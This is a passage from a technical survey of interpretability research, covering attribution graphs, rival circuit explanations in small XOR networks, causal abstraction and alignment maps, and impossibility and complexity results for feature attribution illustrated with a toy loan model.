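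Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked a language model to group a graph's features based on descriptions of them. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. To compare these groups with human-made ones, they gave another language model a description of a group and ten text samples, and asked which five activated the group's features. The second model was right about 82% of the time for both model-made and human-made groups, and 55% of the time for random groups. This test shows that the groups are coherent, but not that they caused anything.

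Their second test comes closer to testing causation. They wrote 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the hidden step and half with a country. The automatic method found a group for the hidden step in 97 of them, and suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely. But on arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process without a transcoder, which removes the transcoder's errors from the graph. They instead trace the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Earlier work had found that circuits of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of learned features. They describe each group of neurons by the input words that drive it and the output words it promotes, then test how well another model can predict the group's actual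 scores from the description. For the input words, automatic and human descriptions did about equally well on average, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For the output words, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. The researchers also repeated their analyses on a model with 32 billion weights.

Two scores now measure how much of the attribution a graph accounts for. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from identified features, counting influential nodes more heavily. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through such features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) calculates both for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. The paper's software groups features by how they respond to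 a few related prompts.

| | Human groups | Automatic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 21 | 458 |
| Number of groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Even with 458 features, nearly half the influence in the field's favourite example bypasses the labelled groups. The scores also don't measure whether the replacement model computes its outputs the way the original does. If the transcoder has replaced a chain of steps with a shortcut, a graph can score highly and still be wrong about the original model.

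Birardi and Paulo repeated the California swap for all 2,450 ordered pairs of different US states. They redirected the answer to the intended capital in 73% of cases, compared with 0.7% for randomly chosen features and 4% for the most influential features in the graph. They tried several combinations and strengths for each pair and counted the best, which raises the success rate, but they did the same for the random features. They also let the attention patterns change, which makes success less likely to result merely from how the test was set up. Success varied widely by subject: 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

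The poor result for the most influential features supports the argument by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, that a high attribution does not show that a neuron was either necessary or sufficient for an output. In a sentiment task, they scaled up the activations of the three features with the highest attributions and held them fixed while making small changes to the prompt. The output stayed the same only 46% of the time. Their own method, which searches for a small set of units that keeps the output fixed, kept it the same 92% of the time, using fewer than two units on average.

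But that method sets each unit to 6.5 times its highest observed activation, and a unit that can force an output at that level may not be what originally produced it. For example, holding h2 at 13 in the loan network would get almost anyone refused, including applicants with no debt, whose h2 was 0.

### Images, proteins and unspoken words

Circuit tracing also works outside language. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies it to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, extend it to diffusion transformers, which create images by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains a single feature at one layer, position and step, and can take about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end GPU. Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to trace systematic errors, such as the model giving an object the same colour whatever the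 prompt specifies, and to correct some of them. Nobody can yet combine such graphs to explain a whole image.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a technique called the Jacobian lens to look for internal representations that Claude could put into words. They found a small, changing set of concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next token, and called this set the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, write in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space lies within a band of intermediate layers.

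According to Anthropic, representations in Claude's J-space causally affect its performance on some reasoning tasks. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

This makes it much easier to find an unspoken step like "Texas", because the researcher gets a word instead of many features to label. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how each led to the next. Anthropic also reports that the model doesn't use the J-space for most of what it does, including grammar and recalling simple facts. Researchers still need some form of circuit tracing for those tasks.

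### What should the research aim for?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan for models that would reveal faults such as a tendency to deceive. He said Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also pointed out that opacity prevents AI from being used for some purposes, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

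The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this effort starts at the wrong level. They see AI models as complex systems, like the weather, that nobody can reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They also doubt that any explanation of a terabyte-sized model could be short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start with high-level patterns in a model's activations and work downwards.

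Google DeepMind's interpretability team also lowered its ambitions. In March 2025 it gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, and reported that they had done worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests. In December 2025 the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from complete reverse engineering and would instead choose concrete safety problems, measure progress on test tasks and try simple methods first. Barez and colleagues now list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations.

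The circuit-tracing results partly support both sides. Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion about overwhelmingly large graphs supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete explanations. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so it is far from a reliable brain scan, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety. But the state swaps show that a partial account can correctly predict what will change an output, even when about half the influence remains unlabelled. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, like the one about balloons, is about whole models and doesn't rule out such accounts.

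The pragmatic approach also gives up some ability to explain outputs. A linear classifier that flags harmful requests may be more useful to a safety team than an attribution graph, but it only detects a pattern in the model's activations. The model may not have used that pattern when it refused a request, so explaining the refusal would still require an intervention.

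## Does a network's behaviour have only one correct mechanistic explanation?

When researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones and got Sacramento, the result fitted their two-step account of the Dallas prompt. How strongly it supports that account depends on whether a rival account would have failed the same test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Researchers rarely say they assume that only one explanation is valid, but they often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one.

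### Matching an algorithm to a network

With different weights, the loan network can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

h1 = max(0, a + b)  
h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)  
score = h1 − 2·h2

The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if the score is at least 1. One explanation is that h1 stands for "a or b", h2 stands for "a and b", and the last step gives 1 when the first is true and the second is false. In a rival explanation, h1 and h2 stand for the same things, but the last step gives 1 whenever exactly one of them is true. No ordinary input can distinguish the two explanations, because "a and b" is never true when "a or b" is false.

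An interchange intervention can separate them. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but overwrite some activations with the values they had on another input, the donor. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Here are three such swaps for h2:

| Base (a, b) | Donor (a, b) | h1 | h2 from donor | Score | Network | "Or, but not and" | "Or differs from and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
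| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and donor pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Four inputs make 16 pairs. The first explanation matches the network on all 16 pairs for both h1 and h2, so its IIA is 1. The second fails on one pair for each unit, so its IIA is 15/16.

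IIA is a practical measure of causal abstraction, the relation between a network and a simpler algorithm whose steps respond to interventions as the matching parts of the network do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two translations. The first, τ, turns states of the network L into values of the variables in the algorithm H. The second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two must satisfy

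τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run(Lᵢ) is the state that L reaches after the intervention. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. In the simplest case, a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units and no unit belongs to two groups.

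Several algorithms can each have a perfect IIA for the same network. A third account of the XOR network is that it counts the ones in its input and outputs 1 if the count is exactly one. This account also passes all 16 tests if we match the count to h1 and h2 together, because swapping both units swaps everything the score depends on.

Those two surviving accounts are similar, but larger networks can have explanations that differ more. Suppose we add two units, k1 = max(0, a − b) and k2 = max(0, b − a), and add their activations to the score. The units h1 and h2 still compute XOR without the new ones. The new units also compute XOR on their own, because k1 is active only for "a without b" and k2 only for "b without a". Each pair is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

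### 85 circuits in one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations of this kind in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR without error. They used the two strategies common in interpretability research.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every unit so that the gates fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

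The readings listed for another of their XOR networks help to explain the large number. On one reading, two units in the second hidden layer always take opposite values, so four different gates fit the output unit equally well. The gates differ only on combinations of those two values that never occur.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. This should be stricter, because interchange interventions can produce combinations of activations that ordinary inputs never do. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tried to match their steps to every subset of units. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm. The test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

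They then trained networks on various logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the width grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The true number of readings is higher, because they skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

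The number of rival explanations fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to four gates, with no statistically significant change beyond that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its units more efficiently. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn a vast range of tasks, have fewer spare units that could support rival explanations. But a trend that levels off after four gates is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

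Their largest test used a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, so they searched its last few layers, which contain only ten units including the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each would extend to a circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit. The result suggests that the problem of multiple valid explanations persists with realistic data, but the count covers only the last few layers.

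Choosing the simplest explanation didn't identify a single correct one either. Several candidates were often about equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Rival circuits in language models

Enumerating all the circuits of a language model would take too much computation, but researchers can run a search algorithm many times and compare the circuits it finds. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits.

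The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated a search with tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm returns one of a large set of interchangeable circuits, and that structural differences alone don't show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

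This is a milder kind of non-uniqueness than Méloux and colleagues found, because thousands of circuits that do the same thing in the same way wouldn't be rival theories of how the model works. Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. However, their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so the tests would have missed differences between features inside a component.

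Some of the instability comes from the search procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a component's importance varies from one input to the next, even when researchers measure its causal effect exactly. A search has to average these measurements and apply a cut-off, so slightly different examples can change whether a component is included in the circuit. The exact measurements cover only two tasks in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

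Separately trained networks can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are always right, but the smallest circuit that carries the answer has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation that holds for one network may therefore be wrong for another that behaves identically.

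### Any algorithm in any network

So far, each step of an algorithm has corresponded to particular units. But trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They swap part of the result and then convert it back into activations. The map is often a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

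Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complex as we like, any algorithm for a task will align perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some setting of the activations, in every layer.
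- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second and third conditions suggest how such a map can exist. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. If every output is reachable, the map can then convert the altered variables into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to pass information through.

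The XOR network with two hidden units breaks the second condition, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. An algorithm with a separate step for "a without b" must distinguish these inputs, so no map can align it with that network. This limit doesn't apply to large models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

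Sutter and colleagues also tested whether software can learn such maps from examples. In one task, the model is given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. The candidate algorithm has one internal step, which records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Using a complex map, they reached a perfect IIA in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the model with 410 million weights, their most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

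This experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It is also more worrying in practice, because a researcher who saw only the IIA would conclude that a network with random weights runs an algorithm for working out who received the mango.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative. They have no accepted principle for deciding which maps to allow between these extremes.

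### Restricting the map

One answer is to accept the linear restriction. In the mango task, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, as we would hope if the map were finding something the model had learned. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks, however, including one that records a symbol's position by the size of its activation pattern instead of its direction.

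Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more meaningful, but say they can't justify it formally. The IIA of their linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task by itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for.

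Other restrictions also help, but only partly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable its own group of units, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. No restriction on maps rules out any of the 85 XOR circuits, because Méloux and colleagues found them without using a map.

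### Explanations that carry over to new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem in philosophy, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map gives real control over the network's behaviour. But they think most of these algorithms lack explanatory value.

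They hold that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in cases nobody has examined. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in that both match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. If she fails, we would conclude that she wasn't using that general method.

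The experiments on random networks give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that weren't in the maps' training examples, the IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general step that the model performs. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

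Testing whether explanations generalise to new inputs therefore guards well against maps that are too powerful, but it helps less in choosing among the XOR circuits. Apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, XOR has only four inputs, and all 85 circuits handle them correctly, so there are no new cases on which the circuits could disagree unless someone also intervenes on their internal units.

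### Stable circuits

Another response addresses how circuits change with the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts with any search algorithm and a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this many times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the searches include it with a probability above a threshold τ (a different τ from the translation above), and as outside the circuit if they exclude it with a probability above τ. It leaves the remaining components undecided.

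Anani and colleagues prove that, with a confidence level chosen in advance, a certified verdict will stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, if p and τ are both 0.9, then r = log 0.6 / log 0.9 ≈ 4.8, so the guarantee covers any four changes. In tests on image models and GPT-2, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary circuits.

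This is useful to an auditor, who can at least expect a colleague using slightly different photographs to find the same certified components. But a stable explanation may not be the only correct one. In the XOR network with four hidden units, an algorithm that always chose h1 and h2 would be perfectly stable, even though k1 and k2 form an equally good circuit.

### Does it matter if there are several?

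Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that a behaviour can have several acceptable explanations, as long as each one predicts the behaviour and lets people control it. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

This answer has already come up in a dispute over alignment maps. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant in the network's normal operation, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the output. Both points can be true, because an engineer who wants to steer a model needs less from an explanation than an investigator who wants to know what happened in a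 particular run.

The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations predict the same result for every intervention someone might want to make. The two circuits in the four-unit XOR network give the same output for every input. But an engineer who believed that h1 and h2 were the whole mechanism, and disabled them to stop the behaviour, would find that the network still computed XOR. A pragmatist therefore has to say in advance which predictions and kinds of control an explanation should support.

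### Several sets of neurons for one answer

A single output has only one complete record, so doubts about uniqueness concern the shorter accounts people draw from that record. Geiger and colleagues concede that it is hard to see what more we could demand than a causal abstraction to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. Their appeal to new cases is therefore least helpful to someone who only wants to know about one output.

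Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether a model's individual answers have unique explanations. Yavuz started from a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire asked a model a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered Simba, but removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

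Yavuz wrote 20 similar questions and tested three smaller models on them, with between one and two billion weights. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate step to the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

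In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change which of two candidate answers the model preferred. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The sample is small, and the evidence for the separate subsets comes from the scores of the candidate answers, not from text that the models wrote. Part of the effect was simply disruption, since activations from an unrelated question often lowered the correct answer's lead too.

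On the interventionist view, explanations that cite separate subsets don't contradict each other if changing either subset could have changed the answer. The refused loan applicant would have been approved with either a debt of 10,000 or an income of 90,000, so it would be a mistake to present one of these as the only reason for the refusal. For the Dallas prompt, the state swaps show that the Texas features can determine which capital Claude names, but they don't rule out other sets of features that could also do so.

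Redundancy can also hide causes. In the four-unit XOR network, the input (1, 0) gives a score of 2, 1 from each pair of units. If we remove either pair, the output is still 1, so an investigator who tested the pairs separately might conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both changes the output to 0.

The evidence from language models is narrower than that from toy networks. Researchers have exhaustively counted incompatible algorithms only in networks with a handful of units. In language models with up to about two billion weights, they have found interchangeable circuits and alternative sets of neurons, which is a weaker result. The experiments with random weights used models with up to 410 million weights. In all this work, researchers have not counted the rival explanations of a single answer from a large commercial model.

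Explanations based only on the inputs avoid most of these difficulties. For each of the four inputs, all 85 XOR circuits give the same output, even though their internal parts differ.

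## What do theorems on attribution and complexity rule out?

An explanation based only on the inputs doesn't have to choose between rival circuits. The most common kind is an attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. But a contribution is always relative to some point of comparison, so two people who agree about everything the network does can still score the same refusal differently.

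### Dividing up the score

Many attribution methods rest on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. In attribution, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, a case chosen for comparison. We start from the baseline, change the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much each change moves the score. These effects depend on the order of the changes, so an input's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders.

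The refused applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 3 and a score of −3. If the baseline is someone with no income and no debt, whose score is 0, there are two orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +4 (from 0 to 4) | −7 (from 4 to −3) |
| Debt first | +1 (from −4 to −3) | −4 (from 0 to −4) |
| Average | +2.5 | −5.5 |

The two averages add up to −3, the whole difference. They suggest that the debt caused the refusal and the income partly offset the debt.

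The baseline could instead be an approved applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 3, whose score is 2. The two applicants differ only in income, so income gets an attribution of −5 and debt gets 0. These attributions also add up to the whole difference in score, but they assign all of it to income. Neither set of attributions is mistaken. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with nothing, and the second explains why she scored lower than one particular successful applicant. The baseline is the foil, the alternative with which we compare the output, so whoever chooses it largely decides the explanation.

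SHAP, the best-known software for such scores, usually averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. This makes the choice of baselines less noticeable, but the scores still depend on it. If the bank gave our two baselines equal weight, income would score −1.25 and debt −2.75, and a different mix of past applicants would give different scores. Exact calculation also becomes slow, because a model with 20 inputs has over a million combinations of baseline and actual values.

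### Scores that don't show what to change

The applicant probably wants to know what would get her the loan, and the second set of scores would mislead her. Debt scores 0, though cutting it to 1 would get her approved, and income scores −5, though earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the effects of each small step.

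The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when one input changes within a certain range, such as "more income would help" and "more income would hurt". In that position, nobody can guarantee a better result than guessing. Suppose a test correctly accepts the first hypothesis at a rate of at least p, and correctly accepts the second at a rate of at least q, whichever model it faces. Then

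p + q ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves p + q = 1.

Two invented networks with a single input show why:

Network A: score = income  
Network B: score = 3·income − 4·max(0, income − 2)

Both networks output 0 for an income of 0 and 4 for an income of 4. With 0 as the baseline, any complete method must therefore give the income of 4 an attribution of +4 in both. But network B's output falls once income passes 2, so a raise would help this applicant in A and hurt her in B. The proof constructs such a pair for any two local behaviours by altering the models away from the applicant until their attributions match. It assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question, and that the model could be any member of a family rich enough to include the altered versions, such as ReLU networks.

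People may not need a guarantee against the worst case, and trained networks might not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and used the methods to judge whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the actual input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

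Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on how long patients survived. The example of the applicant's debt shows that even a value of zero doesn't support that conclusion.

There are several ways around the theorem. For a linear model, the usual methods all give the right answer. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the actual input, is reliable for a very small change in one input. The most general way is to change the input and run the model again, as interventionists recommend, instead of inferring the answer from scores. If the output can't change faster than the input, about five runs at random points give an over 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. For ten inputs together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number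 of runs at roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This approach is therefore more practical for an applicant who could change two or three things than for an engineer working with a million pixels.

### Methods that disagree

Different methods give different scores even for the same network, applicant and baseline. In this table, "gradient × input" multiplies each slope by the input's value.

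| Method | Baseline (income, debt) | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | +1 | −3 |
| Gradient × input | None | +4 | −9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0, 0 | +4 | −7 |
| Shapley value | 0, 0 | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| Shapley value | 9, 3 | −5 | 0 |

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

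They then compared six methods on models that handled criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On photographs, two methods that scored blocks of pixels ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that scored single pixels were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001. The methods also tended to disagree more on data with more inputs.

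Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. "Gradient × input" agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the actual input. The second also accounts for the size of the input or its distance from the baseline. Both measurements can be correct at once, as in the loan network.

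But people who use these methods seem to treat them as competing answers to the same question. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to a second group and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree about them, and letting developers adjust how much disagreement remains. This would help a bank avoid giving conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Every complete method gives networks A and B the same +4, yet it would be wrong to conclude that more income would help in B. Training for agreement also produces a different model, so it can't settle what caused an output of the old one.

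Another impossibility result concerns inputs that rise and fall together, such as salary and income tax. Of two equally accurate networks, one may rely more on salary and the other more on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking that places one input above the other and stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them. The proof takes four lines, and software has checked it. A bank can avoid the problem by reporting a tie, or by explaining only the network that made the decision and accepting that the explanation may change when it retrains the network. The second option has little downside when the question is about a single past output.

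### Reasons instead of scores

Sufficient and contrastive reasons explain an output without scoring the inputs. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can change the output if they are altered while the others stay the same.

Suppose a lender asks three yes-or-no questions and approves anyone who has a job and also has either savings or a guarantor. An applicant who answers no to all three is refused. Her lack of a job is a sufficient reason, because no other answers could have made up for it. Her lack of both savings and a guarantor is another, because even a job wouldn't have helped. The smallest contrastive reasons are the pairs job and savings, and job and guarantor, because she would have to change both answers in one of these pairs to be approved. Each sufficient reason shares at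 least one question with each contrastive reason. This always holds, because a change that left a whole sufficient reason untouched couldn't alter the output.

These reasons need no baseline, and they show the applicant directly what would and wouldn't have made a difference. But they must hold whatever values the other inputs take, which is a very strict condition. In the loan network, a debt of 3 doesn't guarantee a refusal, because someone with an income of 9 would be approved. An income of 4 doesn't guarantee a refusal either. The only sufficient reason is the income and the debt together, which merely repeats the application.

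Researchers therefore often use a looser definition, in which a set of inputs S is a sufficient reason if

Pr(output stays the same | inputs in S stay the same) ≥ δ

for some threshold δ, such as 0.95. Approval takes a score of at least 2, so someone with a debt of 3 needs an income of at least 9. If at least 95% of applicants with that debt earn less, the debt alone is now a sufficient reason. But the definition again depends on a reference population, so the problem of choosing a baseline returns in another form.

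### How hard the reasons are to find

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, few enough to check by hand, but 100 questions have about 10³⁰. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) ask whether a cleverer method could avoid checking them all. They compare neural networks with linear models and with a kind of decision diagram that includes decision trees, all with yes-or-no inputs.

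| Question about one output | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs fix it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, we can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If someone claims that changing three particular answers would get an applicant approved, we can check the claim by running the network once, but finding those three answers is hard. For a coNP-complete problem, such as checking whether certain inputs fix the output, one counterexample refutes the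 claim, but confirming it may require ruling out every combination of the other inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, in the bottom right corner, combines both difficulties, since we have to search through many sets and each one is hard to check.

A linear model is easier because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. We can rank the inputs by how far each could move the score against the decision, then hold them fixed in that order until the rest can no longer reverse the decision. But counting how many combinations of the remaining answers lead to approval is as hard for linear models as for networks, while for decision diagrams it is fast. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability, and a fast method can still return a reason too long for anyone to follow.

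For single outputs of a neural network, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that using the looser definition or accepting a less than perfect answer generally doesn't make the search easier. Finding a set from which nothing more can be removed is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. No fast method can guarantee a set within some bounded multiple of the smallest size unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

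Part of the trouble is that holding more inputs fixed can make the output less certain. If half the lender's applicants answer yes to each question, independently of their other answers, 62.5% are refused. For an applicant with a job but no savings and no guarantor, holding only her job fixed lowers the chance of refusal to 25%, because the job counts in her favour. A method that removes inputs one at a time can therefore stop at a set that looks as small as possible, even though it could have removed two more at once.

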